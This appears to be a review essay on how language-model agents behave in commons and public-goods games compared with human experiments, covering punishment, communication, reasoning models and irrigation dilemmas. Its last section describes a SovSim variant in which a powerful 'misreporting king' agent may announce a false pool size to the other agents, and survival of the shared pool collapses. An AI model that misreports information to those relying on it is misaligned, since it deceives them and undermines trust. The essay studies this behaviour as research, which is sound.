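*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026), a workshop paper, describes a game in which the right amount to pay is much harder to calculate. In each of ten simulated decades, three companies decide what share of their capital to spend on slowing climate change. Spending reduces everyone's risk of damage from extreme weather, so each company would prefer that the others paid. The researchers compared agents running on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini with two programs trained by trial and error, one representing companies that each maximised their own profit and the other a planner that maximised the total.

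Both language models spent far more than the profit-seeking companies, and more than even the planner. This is a costlier version of paying for safety at low risk. Adding a table of each option's immediate costs and benefits reduced the spending, as did removing all mention of climate, but neither change brought it down to the planner's level. Difficulty with numbers may explain part of the excess, and so may attitudes learned from text about climate change.

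The researchers also had people play the companies, and reported that the agents behaved more like these people than like the profit-seeking programs. But only three people took part, in one game. Another three might have spent much more or much less, so the comparison is very weak evidence of whether agents over-invest by human standards. The people also faced investors whose behaviour came from a recording of language-model agents.

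More human data exist for Port of Mars, a game in which five players live in a Martian settlement whose shared infrastructure wears out and suffers random accidents. Players divide their time between maintaining the infrastructure and collecting resources for points. They can also play "dirty cards", which earn points but damage the infrastructure. If it fails, everyone loses. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) reports games played by agents on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The settlement survived all nine rounds in 81% of these games, a significantly higher rate than in recent online experiments with people.

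The agents had some advantages, however. They held a meeting in every round, and without it survival fell to 71%. The researchers had also assigned each agent a different degree of concern for others. The most altruistic agent spent about seven blocks of time per round on maintenance, and the most competitive about three. Settlements tended to fail when the altruistic agents did less maintenance, so the 81% reflects this mix of characters and is little evidence of how the model would play without them.

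In another test, Slumbers and colleagues gave agents descriptions of four cultural outlooks from a study with human players. The four groups of agents ranked in the same order as the human groups by how often they played dirty cards. But agents with a communal outlook spent about twice as much on maintenance as those with an individualist outlook, whereas the human groups hardly differed. The agents may have acted out their descriptions more consistently than people live up to the values they report in a survey.

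### Scripted partners and mixed groups

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested how far agents respond to others by putting single agents with five scripted partners, who always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4 or copied the group's average. The agent should pay nothing when its partners always pay 0, because the target is out of reach, and when they always pay 4, because the group reaches the target without it.

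No model consistently played perfectly. Agents did so in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of these the best contribution was the equal share that most agents paid anyway. Early payments were not necessarily mistakes, because the agents did not know that their partners followed a script and had to learn how they behaved. But some agents kept paying after the outcome was certain. On average, Qwen's agents paid another 12 units with partners who gave nothing, and Grok's paid another 16 with partners who always gave 4. Claude's, Gemini's and GPT's agents paid about one unit or less after that point. The prompt listed past contributions but not their total, so addition errors may explain some of the waste.

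These results also show that the habit is not completely rigid, since the agents adjusted to other players, though hardly at all to the level of risk. With the three partners who always contributed a fixed amount, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. The level of risk, including its combined effect with the partner, explained at most 5%. It would have explained half for a player who always chose the best response.

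Strategies that work well among copies of the same model can fail in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but five of them with one Qwen agent succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents contributed no more than the target required, so a single missing contribution of two units in the last round was enough to make the group fail. Claude's and Grok's groups contributed more than necessary and could absorb the same shortfall. Grok's excess is wasted in a group of its own copies, but it is useful with unreliable partners. Adding one Grok agent to five Qwen agents let the group reach the target in most games.

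Everyone in a group faces the same lottery, so unless loss is certain, agents that pay more for this insurance have lower expected payoffs than those that pay less. This matters if developers keep the agents that earn the most. In a simulated population of six, all in one group, agents that copied higher earners mostly ended up playing like Qwen. At 90% risk, they reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the researchers had picked a model at random. In a population of 30 with randomly formed groups, Gemini's strategy did best at 50% and 90% risk.

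### The same average from different rules

A networked prisoner's dilemma allows a more direct comparison of how people and agents react to other players. Each player has several neighbours and, in each round, either cooperates with all of them or defects against all of them. For each neighbour who cooperates, a player earns 7 points by cooperating or 10 by defecting. Neighbours who defect add nothing to the player's score, so defecting earns more whenever at least one neighbour cooperates.

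In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with nine open-weight models, using the same networks and payoffs. They called the two choices "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. Cooperation varied widely between the models, and the researchers chose a version of Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average cooperation rate was closest to people's.

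Cooperation among these agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and agents in 29%. On a more irregular network, the figures were 41% and 31%. The match on the grid partly results from how the researchers chose the model. They had not used the irregular network for that choice, so it is more informative that agents, like people, cooperated at similar rates on both networks.

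On the grid, cooperation rates varied much less among agents than among people, with standard deviations of 7 and 17 percentage points respectively. The gap was small on the irregular network. The agents also followed different rules in deciding whether to cooperate. People who had just cooperated became more likely to do so again as more of their neighbours cooperated. Among agents on the grid that had just cooperated, the probability of cooperating again differed from the human value by 39 percentage points on average. After defecting, agents responded to their neighbours in the opposite direction from people.

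Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, because some people in the original experiment may have done so too. On the grid, this reduced the 39-point difference to 25 points and brought the spread of behaviour closer to that of the human players, but the remaining agents still did not respond to their neighbours as people do.

Such differences matter when a researcher uses agents to predict the effects of a change. Suppose each person's probability of cooperating is 20% plus half the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. Cooperation then settles at 40%. Simulated agents that cooperate 40% of the time regardless of their neighbours would match this average. If half of each player's neighbours then became permanent defectors, cooperation among the remaining people would fall to about 27%, while the remaining simulated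 agents would still cooperate 40% of the time.

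## Communication and punishment

In most of the games described so far, players could respond to one another only through what they harvested or contributed. Players who can talk can also agree on a limit, and those who can fine or exclude one another can penalise anyone who exceeds it. Talking often helps people a great deal, and people will pay to punish free-riders even when they gain nothing by it. Agents usually benefit from talking too, but punishment helps them less reliably, and in one set of experiments it reduced contributions.

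### Why standard theory expects neither to work

Suppose the eight users in the appropriation game talk and all promise to keep to the group optimum of 36 tokens, with four of them putting in five tokens each and the other four putting in four each. A user who promised five tokens and keeps the promise earns a surplus of 45. Putting in ten tokens instead raises it to 77.5, and a user with 25 tokens can raise it to 105 by putting in 20. Economists call such promises cheap talk because they don't change the payoffs. Selfish users would therefore promise whatever the others wanted to hear, harvest as before, and expect everyone else to do the same.

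Fines have a different problem, which is that enforcing the agreement is itself a public good. Suppose any user can pay 1 point to take 3 points from another. The user who put in ten tokens gained 32.5 points, so the others must spend at least 11 points to cancel the gain. But the extra harvest reduced each of their earnings by only 5 or 6.25 points, so no single user would pay for the whole fine. If all seven share the cost, each would rather leave it to the other six. In a known last round, a fine cannot improve later behaviour, so selfish users would not impose one.

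Both arguments assume selfish players. Falk and colleagues showed that low harvests can also be an equilibrium among fair-minded players. Talk can help a group settle on such an equilibrium. A promise also matters to conditional cooperators because it leads them to expect more cooperation from others. Talking also lets a group work out the best harvest together, which helps even if promises don't change anyone's behaviour. This help may be especially important for agents, since many of them get the arithmetic wrong.

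### People who could talk, fine or do both

Ostrom and colleagues tested talk alone, fines alone, and talk followed by fines in the appropriation game. The title of their paper responds to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are but words. Groups that could only talk earned far more than groups that could not communicate, although nothing enforced their agreements. Members kept these agreements better when each person had 10 tokens than when each had 25, which is consistent with there being more to gain from breaking an agreement with 25 tokens.

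People also paid to fine one another. When groups could not communicate, the fees and fines used up their gains from better harvests. The most successful groups discussed the problem and decided for themselves to adopt fines. An earlier version of the paper describes how fishers, irrigators and herders outside the laboratory have also repeatedly made commitments, monitored each other and penalised those who broke their commitments.

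In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Holahan, Lee and Ostrom (2010) had players harvest a regrowing resource on a shared screen in real time. Players again used costly punishment, but it did not increase the total harvest unless they could also talk. This may be because a fine is hard to interpret without an agreed rule. Someone who loses points after a large harvest cannot tell whether the objection was to the amount, the place or the timing. This experiment is a closer human comparison for GovSim than the appropriation game is, and it suggests that agents need a way to agree on a limit before fines will help them much.

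### Agents with and without talk

GovSim's agents normally discuss the resource after each month's harvest. Piatti and colleagues removed this discussion for the four models that had sustained the resource in more than a tenth of their runs (GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude-3 Opus and Qwen-110B). Overuse, the share of individual harvests above the sustainable limit, rose by 22% from an average of about 24% with discussion. Overuse therefore reached about 46% if the increase is in percentage points, or about 29% if it is relative.

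The result covers only models that could already manage the resource some of the time. Discussion could not have helped the four models that emptied the lake in the first month, because it first takes place after the first harvest. For the stronger models, it probably made up for individual mistakes. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest outside a group, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. In most conversations, though, the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Five agents that each often miscalculate can still do well if one of them gets the answer right and the others adopt it.

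Agents in Port of Mars also did better when they could hold a meeting in every round, as Slumbers and colleagues found.

Only the Commons Harvest experiment measured the effect of talk on people and agents in the same game. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues found that talk made little difference to how many apples and trees people left. GPT-4 agents left noticeably more when they could talk, but still fewer than people did. When the agents could not talk, their cooperative resilience score fell sharply as losses of apples became larger and more frequent. The score stayed high in several of the moderate scenarios when they could talk, and dropped mainly when the losses were both frequent and large.

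People had little to gain from talk in this game because they were already protecting the trees in silence, so the result does not show that talk matters less to people than to agents. In the appropriation game, where silent groups did badly, talk helped people greatly. Even in Commons Harvest, people benefited more from talk when the task became harder. In the 1,000-step version with slower regrowth, their resilience scores with talk stayed above 0.79 in all nine scenarios, and the largest gains came in the harsher ones.

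Talk also slightly reduced equality. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the players may have used talk to keep the greedy bot away from the apples. If so, the lower equality was a sign of successful cooperation, because the bot's share shrank.

### What people and agents talked about

People in Commons Harvest sent a message by pressing one of six keys, which labelled it as information, a question, their own plan, a proposal for the group, an agreement, or a comment on an agreement. The agents used the same six labels. Both groups mostly shared information, and people did so more than agents. People also asked more questions, while agents more often stated their own plans. Proposals and agreements were rare in both groups.

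GovSim's agents talked quite differently from human participants. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo classify the agents' messages, and it labelled 54% as negotiation, 45% as information and 1% as being about relationships, a category that included excuses for overfishing and threats of punishment. An agent that had taken too much usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share. Agents running on GPT-4-turbo often proposed limits lower than sustainability required.

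The rules of the two games probably explain much of this contrast. GovSim's fishers have a catch to divide, so they have something to negotiate. Players in Commons Harvest can protect a tree alone, but they benefit from knowing where the bot is. The studies also used different categories, as Piatti and colleagues counted a proposed solution as information, while Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues put group proposals in a separate category. GPT-4-turbo's labels are only approximate, since a human annotator agreed with 72 of the 100 they checked.

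Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also used a program that places messages with similar meanings close together on a map. The human messages clustered tightly, the agents' messages were widely spread, and the two groups did not overlap. The researchers concluded that people and agents frame information in fundamentally different ways. However, the people spoke Spanish in ten-second clips while playing, and the agents wrote up to 50 words of English at a time. The program is designed to handle several languages, but differences between hurried speech and composed text could still explain much of the separation.

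### How people use punishment

Fehr and Gächter (2000) had people play a public-goods game both with and without the option to pay to reduce other players' earnings. Some participants stayed in the same group, and others joined new groups after every round. In both settings, contributions fell towards zero without punishment and were much higher with it, coming close to the maximum in fixed groups. People punished free-riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below those of the others. This was also true in changing groups, although the free-riders' next partners would benefit from any improvement.

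Higher contributions do not necessarily leave a group better off. In the earlier four-player example, free-riding gains a player 12 points a round. If 1 point of punishment removes 3, the others can cancel this gain by spending 4 points. The group then loses 16 points, the 4 spent and the 12 removed. If the free-rider gives everything from then on, the group gains 12 points a round, so it needs two rounds to come out ahead. If the game ends sooner, or the free-rider ignores the punishment, the group would have been better off without it. Fehr and Gächter's groups likewise lost earnings to punishment in the early rounds and gained from it later, as contributions rose and fewer players needed punishing.

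People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free-riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game in cities around the world and measured what they called antisocial punishment, in which someone punishes a person who gave at least as much as they did. It was rare in cities such as Boston and Melbourne, where punishment raised contributions. It was common in others, including Athens and Muscat, where the option to punish had little effect on contributions. Antisocial punishment was more common in societies with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. The human baseline for punishment therefore depends a good deal on where the participants live.

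### Punishment among small models

Bin Tareaf added punishment to SILICA's ten-round public-goods game. After each round, an agent could spend up to 10 points punishing each of the other players, and each point spent took 3 points from the punished player. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter used the same ratio in their experiment with people, so their results are a close comparison.

The option to punish lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models for which the difference could be tested, by as much as 53% of the endowment. In the median model, at least one agent punished in 97% of runs, and agents spent 2.5 points each per round on punishment. At full effect, this would remove another 7.5 points per agent, for a total loss of 10. Full cooperation adds only 12 points to each player's earnings, so punishment at this rate would cancel most of the gain. Members of a group that contributed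 half would end up with 16 points each, less than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed or punished.

Bin Tareaf concludes that agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people, but the comparison is not quite even because the two groups started from different contribution levels. People contribute little by the last round of the ordinary game, so punishment has plenty of room to raise their contributions. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B were already contributing almost everything, so their contributions could hardly rise, and any disturbance was likely to lower them. A better test would first put the agents in a game where they free-ride and then add punishment.

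The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, and their contributions did not change. The correlation alone does not establish which came first, since agents may also have spent more on punishment because others were giving less. But the ordinary game and the punishment game differed only in the option to punish, so adding that option caused the falls in the four models.

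Knowing whom the agents punished would help explain the fall in contributions. If they often punished generous players, as people did in Athens and Muscat, the fall would be an understandable response. If they punished only free-riders, who then gave even less, the agents would differ more fundamentally from people.

### Gossip, exclusion and reputation

People also enforce norms by talking about one another and by refusing to deal with those who behave badly. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tested whether GPT-4o agents could reproduce the results of two human experiments on these behaviours. They started with a simple agent and added prompts until its behaviour matched the human findings.

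In the first experiment, by Jordan and colleagues in 2016, one player kept all of a 10-dollar endowment instead of sharing it, and a bystander could pay 2 dollars to take 6 away from that player. A new player then decided how much money to entrust to the bystander. Players entrusted more to bystanders who had punished than to those who had not, and the punishers did return more.

The basic agents all punished, so punishers could not be compared with non-punishers. When Cross and colleagues gave each agent its own background and personality, some stopped punishing. But other agents trusted punishers and non-punishers about equally until another prompt asked them to consider what kind of person they were dealing with. With both additions, agents sent 50% of their money to punishers and 41% to non-punishers, compared with 62% and 45% among people. People also varied far more, with standard deviations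 of about 37 percentage points, compared with 13 to 16 among agents.

Cross and colleagues then told some agents that nobody would learn whether they had punished. The share who punished fell from 65% to 49%. They interpret this to mean that reputation accounts for some punishment but not most of it. They did not run this version with people, so the result is an untested prediction about human behaviour.

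The second experiment, by Feinberg and colleagues in 2014, was a public-goods game in groups of four that changed every round. In one condition, players could send an anonymous note about a group member to that person's next partners. In another, they could also vote to exclude someone, and two votes kept a player out for a round. People contributed more when they could gossip than in the ordinary game, and more still when they could also exclude someone. Contributions fell over the rounds in the ordinary game and with gossip alone, but rose when exclusion was possible.

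With the prompts from the first experiment, agents also contributed more when they could gossip, but the threat of exclusion did not raise contributions further. Contributions also did not decline in the ordinary game. Cross and colleagues then added a prompt that asked each agent for the best strategy to maximise its long-term earnings. With this prompt, contributions declined in the ordinary game, and the threat of exclusion raised them. The agents reproduced five of the six human findings, but with gossip alone their contributions stayed level, whereas human contributions declined.

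The researchers chose the prompts to produce this match, so it shows that GPT-4o agents can be set up to respond to reputation as people do, but not that they do so by default. The effects also matched in direction but not in size. Relative to the ordinary game, gossip and exclusion together accounted for 89% of the variation in contributions among agents, but 66% among people.

In a further condition, the agents gossiped, voted and also discussed the game before each round. Their contributions rose by another 7%, most clearly in the first round, before they had any experience of one another. This fits the human evidence that talk and penalties work well together, although the original experiment did not include this version of the game.

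### Choosing a group with sanctions

The agents in SILICA could not choose whether punishment was available. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), people chose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Most people at first preferred the group without sanctions, but over time nearly all of them moved to the group with sanctions, where contributions approached the maximum.

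*Corrupted by Reasoning* adapted this experiment for seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. Agents had 20 more tokens for the second stage. In the group with sanctions, agents could spend these tokens to reward or punish a member. Each token spent gave a rewarded member 1 token or took 3 from a punished one. The agents could not talk, and the program reshuffled their labels every round so that no agent could build a reputation.

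The incentive to free-ride grows with the number of agents in a group. In a group of all seven, each token contributed returns about 0.23 to the contributor, compared with 0.8 in a group of two. An agent alone in a group gets back 1.6 per token, so it should contribute everything.

Rewards only move tokens between members, but each token spent on punishment costs the agents 4 in total. Average earnings per round should therefore be

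40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × average punishment tokens spent.

The last column of the table uses this formula to show what each model would have earned if no agent had punished.

| Player | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Earnings per round | Earnings without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 | 51.2 |
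| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0 | 0% | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 37.0 | 47.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.5 | 45.5 |
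| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.8 | 43.2 |
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 | – | – | – |

Llama-3.3-70B's agents contributed close to the human figure, and nearly all of them chose the group with sanctions. But the human row mixes different measures. The 92.9% comes from the final rounds, whereas the agents' percentages are averages over the whole game. The 18.3-token figure probably covers only people in the group with sanctions, because an average over everyone would include the early rounds, when many people were in the other group. Most of the models without special reasoning training also moved quickly into the group with sanctions, without the gradual change of preference that made the human result interesting.

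To enforce contributions, people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. The researchers wonder whether agents that prefer rewards understand deterrence. In this game, though, rewards had the advantage of not reducing the group's total earnings. GPT-4o's agents contributed five fewer tokens on average than Llama's but earned more because they hardly ever punished. The high-effort o3-mini agents each lost more than 10 tokens per round to punishment and ended up with less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

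Punishment has advantages over rewards when a group includes a determined free-rider. In a group of seven, a player who gives 20 tokens instead of none loses about 15.4. To make giving worthwhile for the free-rider, the other six would have to spend 16 tokens on rewards in every round. They could achieve the same by threatening to spend 6 tokens on punishment, and would spend nothing if the threat worked. No agent in Llama's or GPT-4o's groups gave 5 tokens or fewer, so the experiment does not show whether the agents would still prefer rewards in a group with a determined free-rider.

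### Do reasoning models free-ride?

The most widely noted result of *Corrupted by Reasoning* is the difference between ordinary and reasoning models. The four ordinary models never contributed 5 tokens or fewer. o1-mini's agents did so in 69% of their decisions, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. They often gave the standard economic argument that, without sanctions, contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff.

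The reasoning models did not all behave this way. At medium effort, o3-mini's agents always chose the group with sanctions and steadily contributed about 11 tokens. At low effort, they contributed about 9 and rarely free-rode. Average contributions rose with each level of effort, but free-riding was also most common at the highest. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini switched back and forth between cooperation and free-riding, but the researchers could afford only one run of each, so we know little about how they usually play.

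All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI. They differ from Llama and DeepSeek in much more than reasoning training, and probably from GPT-4o as well. The experiments took place between January and March 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

The agents' explanations fit their choices but are limited evidence of what caused them. GPT-4o classified the reasons agents gave for their contributions and found appeals to cooperation in 92% of the explanations from models whose cooperation grew, compared with 28% for o1-mini, whose agents more often referred to free-riding or the Nash equilibrium. An agent asked to justify a contribution of zero is unlikely to appeal to cooperation, so the explanations would probably look much the same whether or not the stated reasons influenced the decision.

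Llama-3.3-70B agents still contributed more than o1-mini agents under several changes to the game, each tested in a single run. Llama's agents gave between 86% and 95% of their endowment in every version. A story about a community project reduced the share of very low contributions among o1-mini's agents from 69% to 46%. When the researchers raised the multiplier on contributions from 1.6 to 2.5, o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4, whereas people usually give more when the return is higher. Llama's average hardly changed. Free-riding is still the selfish choice in a full group at the higher multiplier, but an agent loses less by contributing, so self-interest would not explain the drop.

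Bin Tareaf tested the effect of reasoning more cleanly, by changing only whether each model was asked to reason step by step in SILICA's repeated prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round without this instruction, but its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points when the instruction was added. This is strong evidence that reasoning can make a cooperative model selfish, at least for that model and game.

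Reasoning seems to have the opposite effect in GovSim, where van Erven and colleagues found that reasoning models generally did better than comparable models. Both results make sense if reasoning mainly helps a model find the move that benefits it most. A selfish fisher has a reason to leave fish for next month, but a selfish player in a public-goods game with a known end has no reason to give unless other players will reward giving or punish not giving.

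## Irrigation and other commons with unequal access

Most of the games described so far gave every player the same access to the resource. An irrigation canal differs from GovSim's lake because water flows only if the farmers have first paid or worked to maintain the canal, and because the farmers nearest the source draw water before anyone else. Researchers call these farmers head-enders and those at the far end tail-enders. Head-enders can leave tail-enders without water, but they usually need the tail-enders' labour to maintain the canal.

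### How upstream greed can close a canal

Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues (2012), in *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*, turned this situation into a game for villagers in Colombia and Thailand. Five players, A to E, have positions along a canal, with A nearest the source. Each round, every player receives 10 tokens and decides how many to invest in the canal. The group's total investment determines how much water there is. A takes as much as they like, then B takes from what is left, and so on down to E. A unit of water is worth the same as a token, so a player earns 10 − tokens invested + water taken.

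| Tokens invested by the group | Units of water | Group's earnings at the lowest investment in the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0 | 50 |
| 11–15 | 5 | 44 |
| 16–20 | 20 | 54 |
| 21–25 | 40 | 69 |
| 26–30 | 60 | 84 |
| 31–35 | 75 | 94 |
| 36–40 | 85 | 99 |
| 41–45 | 95 | 104 |
| 46–50 | 100 | 104 |

If everyone is selfish, A takes all the water, so nobody downstream invests. A's own 10 tokens are too few to produce any water, so A doesn't invest either. The group then earns 50, out of a possible 104.

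Suppose everyone invests six tokens, which produces 60 units of water. With equal shares, each player would take 12 units and earn 16. Instead, A takes 24 units, B 18, C 12 and D 6, which leaves nothing for E. D has broken even and E has lost six tokens, so both stop investing. The other three invest 18 tokens in total, but these produce only 20 units. A takes them all, so B and C stop investing too.

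| Round | Tokens invested | Water | A earns | E earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 28 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 24 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Over ten rounds A earns 126, compared with 160 from equal shares. If A were only moderately greedy, taking 20 units each round and leaving 10 for each of the others, A would earn 240 in total. The others would earn 14 a round, still more than they would without a canal. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "stationary bandit" for a ruler who takes more than a fair share but leaves people enough to keep producing.

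### How people invested and shared

Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas (2011) found in *Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons* that head-enders, the players upstream, behaved like stationary bandits in laboratory sessions at Arizona State University and in villages in Thailand and Colombia. They took larger shares than the players downstream, who revolted if the head-enders took far more.

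The 2012 paper covers 32 groups, 24 of villagers and eight of students in Bogotá and Bangkok. Players could not talk, but they learned the group's total investment and, on their turn, how much water was left. In the first ten rounds, when positions were fixed, they earned an average of 14.4 tokens a round, or 72 per group, which is about 40% of the way from the selfish outcome to the best one. People in Colombia invested about four tokens each per round and people in Thailand nearly six. Villagers who irrigate for a living did not invest significantly more than other villagers, and villagers did not invest significantly more than students. The human baseline for this game therefore seems to depend more on the country than on experience with irrigation.

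Average investment in these rounds did not differ significantly by position, but players at A and B took significantly more water than those at D and E. On average, players at E put in more than they got back. Villagers at E also left 27% of the water that reached them, whereas students took it all. In interviews, villagers explained that there are always people further downstream, or that trees and birds may need the last drops. An agent that leaves water at the end of the canal may therefore be doing what many people did, rather than making a mistake.

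Groups invested less after rounds in which the upstream player, A, took a large share of the water. When A had taken 20% or less, groups invested an average of 22.6 tokens in the next round, compared with 17.7 when A had taken half or more. Under the game's rules, that drop cuts the water supply from 40 units to 20.

Greed may not have caused the fall. When a group invests little, there is little water and A can easily take most of it, and a group that invests little in one round often does so again in the next. Holding the group's previous investment constant in a regression, Janssen and colleagues found no clear effect of unequal water shares in the first ten rounds but a strong one in the second ten. In those later rounds, a rise of 0.1 in the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one player gets everything, went with the group investing about one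 token less.

Before the second ten rounds, the groups voted on a rule for sharing the water. Twenty-two chose to rotate the order of access, seven chose an equal quota with random inspections, and three chose a random order each round. Average earnings fell to 13.3 tokens, mainly because of the groups that rotated. When players in those groups were first in line, they invested more and then took most of the water. They invested less when they were further down. Rotation is fair over five rounds but can be very unequal within each one, and the players seem to have reacted to what they saw in each round.

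The paper also reports a larger retaliation effect under the quota, with groups investing 26.9 tokens after A took a fifth or less and 14.8 after A took half or more. But this comparison covers 108 rounds, and the seven quota groups played only 70, so it probably includes other groups.

### A canal that wears out

Anderies, Janssen and colleagues (2012), in *Environmental variability and collective action*, had 21 groups of Arizona State students maintain a canal whose condition carried over between rounds, unlike the canal in the villagers' game, which was reset each round. The canal's condition dropped by 25 percentage points in each of the first ten rounds, and at 45% or below it delivered no water. In the second ten rounds, either this wear or the water supply varied from round to round. The students could chat before each round, then opened and closed their gates in real time. In the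 first ten rounds, groups earned about 77 tokens a round, roughly halfway between the 57.5 predicted for selfish players and the best outcome of 97.8.

Upstream players who took too much water reduced the group's earnings even before anyone stopped investing, because each extra unit of water added less to a crop's earnings than the one before. With a full supply, five players who each took 300 cubic feet would earn 15 tokens each from their crops, or 75 in total. If A and B took enough to maximise their own crops and C took most of the rest, the five would earn 20, 20, 19, 0 and 0, or 59 in total.

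In one group, the player at D never invested and told the others that 50 cents a round, the value of the uninvested tokens, was enough. The player at E repeatedly found no water and complained more and more. Investment fell below what the canal needed, and the canal stopped delivering water in round 14. The rest of the group could not restore it without D.

Resentment was not the only cause of failure. Another group let its canal decay because the players had concluded that they would earn the most by not investing. They had answered only 27% of the questions correctly in a quiz about the game, while groups playing under the same conditions averaged 55%. If agents let a canal fail, we would need to know whether they understood that it could fail.

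### Farmers and agencies in Nepal

Real canals also do well without an outside authority, at least in Nepal. Regmi's *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal* reports a systematic comparison by W. F. Lam, which found that farmer-run systems did better than those run by government agencies on crop yields, cropping intensity, and water delivery to the tail end. Researchers later extended the data to 231 systems, 183 run by farmers and 48 by agencies. They added larger farmer-run systems and smaller agency-run ones to compare systems of similar size, and the earlier relationships became stronger.

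The irrigation game suggests one possible reason. If an agency maintains the canal, head-enders no longer need tail-enders' labour and have less reason to leave them water. But canals weren't randomly assigned to farmers or agencies, and agencies may have taken on harder sites, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from management.

### Language-model farmers on the Amu Darya

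*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) models nine farming households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Every year for 100 years, each household decides how many fields to irrigate. Upstream households draw water first, and the remainder flows into a lake where downstream households have first access to the fish.

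In one version, a language-model agent decides for each household. Its prompt gives the expected water, last year's yield, the costs and the income the household needs to subsist. It also describes the farmer as altruistic, balanced or purely self-interested. The table shows the final budgets of the poorest and richest households for two of these descriptions.

| Model | Altruistic: poorest | Altruistic: richest | Self-interested: poorest | Self-interested: richest |
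|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1,204 | 1,638 | −7,133 | 2,850 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −2,250 | 1,782 | −5,250 | 2,494 |
| QwQ-32B | −970 | 2,193 | −1,215 | 3,250 |

Altruistic farmers left the poorest household better off, but at least one household still ended in debt with every model and description. Upstream greed may not be the only reason. In a related version, the language model also had to work out what game the farmers were playing. Its agents kept paying to irrigate as their debts grew, even when their crops had no water, and never chose to leave every field unirrigated. Human tail-enders, by contrast, cut their investment when they got too little back.

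Shi and colleagues had much better results with a tax that rose with the number of fields irrigated. All nine households ended with between 4,042 and 4,620. They conclude that prompts alone are not enough to produce sustainable behaviour. However, in the taxed version a conventional game solver chose how many fields to irrigate, so the comparison changes the decision-maker as well as the incentives. Without the tax, the solver's households ended with between −246 and 3,310, so the tax clearly helped the solver. Researchers would have to add the tax to the language-model agents' game to find out whether it would help them too.

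### Bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes SovSim, in which one agent has more power than the others. Four copies of a model share a pool of up to 120 dollars, and whatever they leave doubles before the next of the 12 rounds. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves, so the group earns most if nobody takes anything. In the equal version, all four choose at the same time and can take up to 30 dollars each. The other versions give one of them a special role:

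- A boss sees what the three workers have taken and then chooses, with the same limit of 30 dollars.
- A king sees what the three peasants have taken and can then take everything that remains.
- A misreporting king has the same power and is also the only one who sees the true size of the pool. The king announces a figure, true or false, before the peasants choose.

Averaged over eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than in the equal game, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a misreporting king. The table gives the rates for six of the models, each with five runs per version.

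| Model | Equal | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

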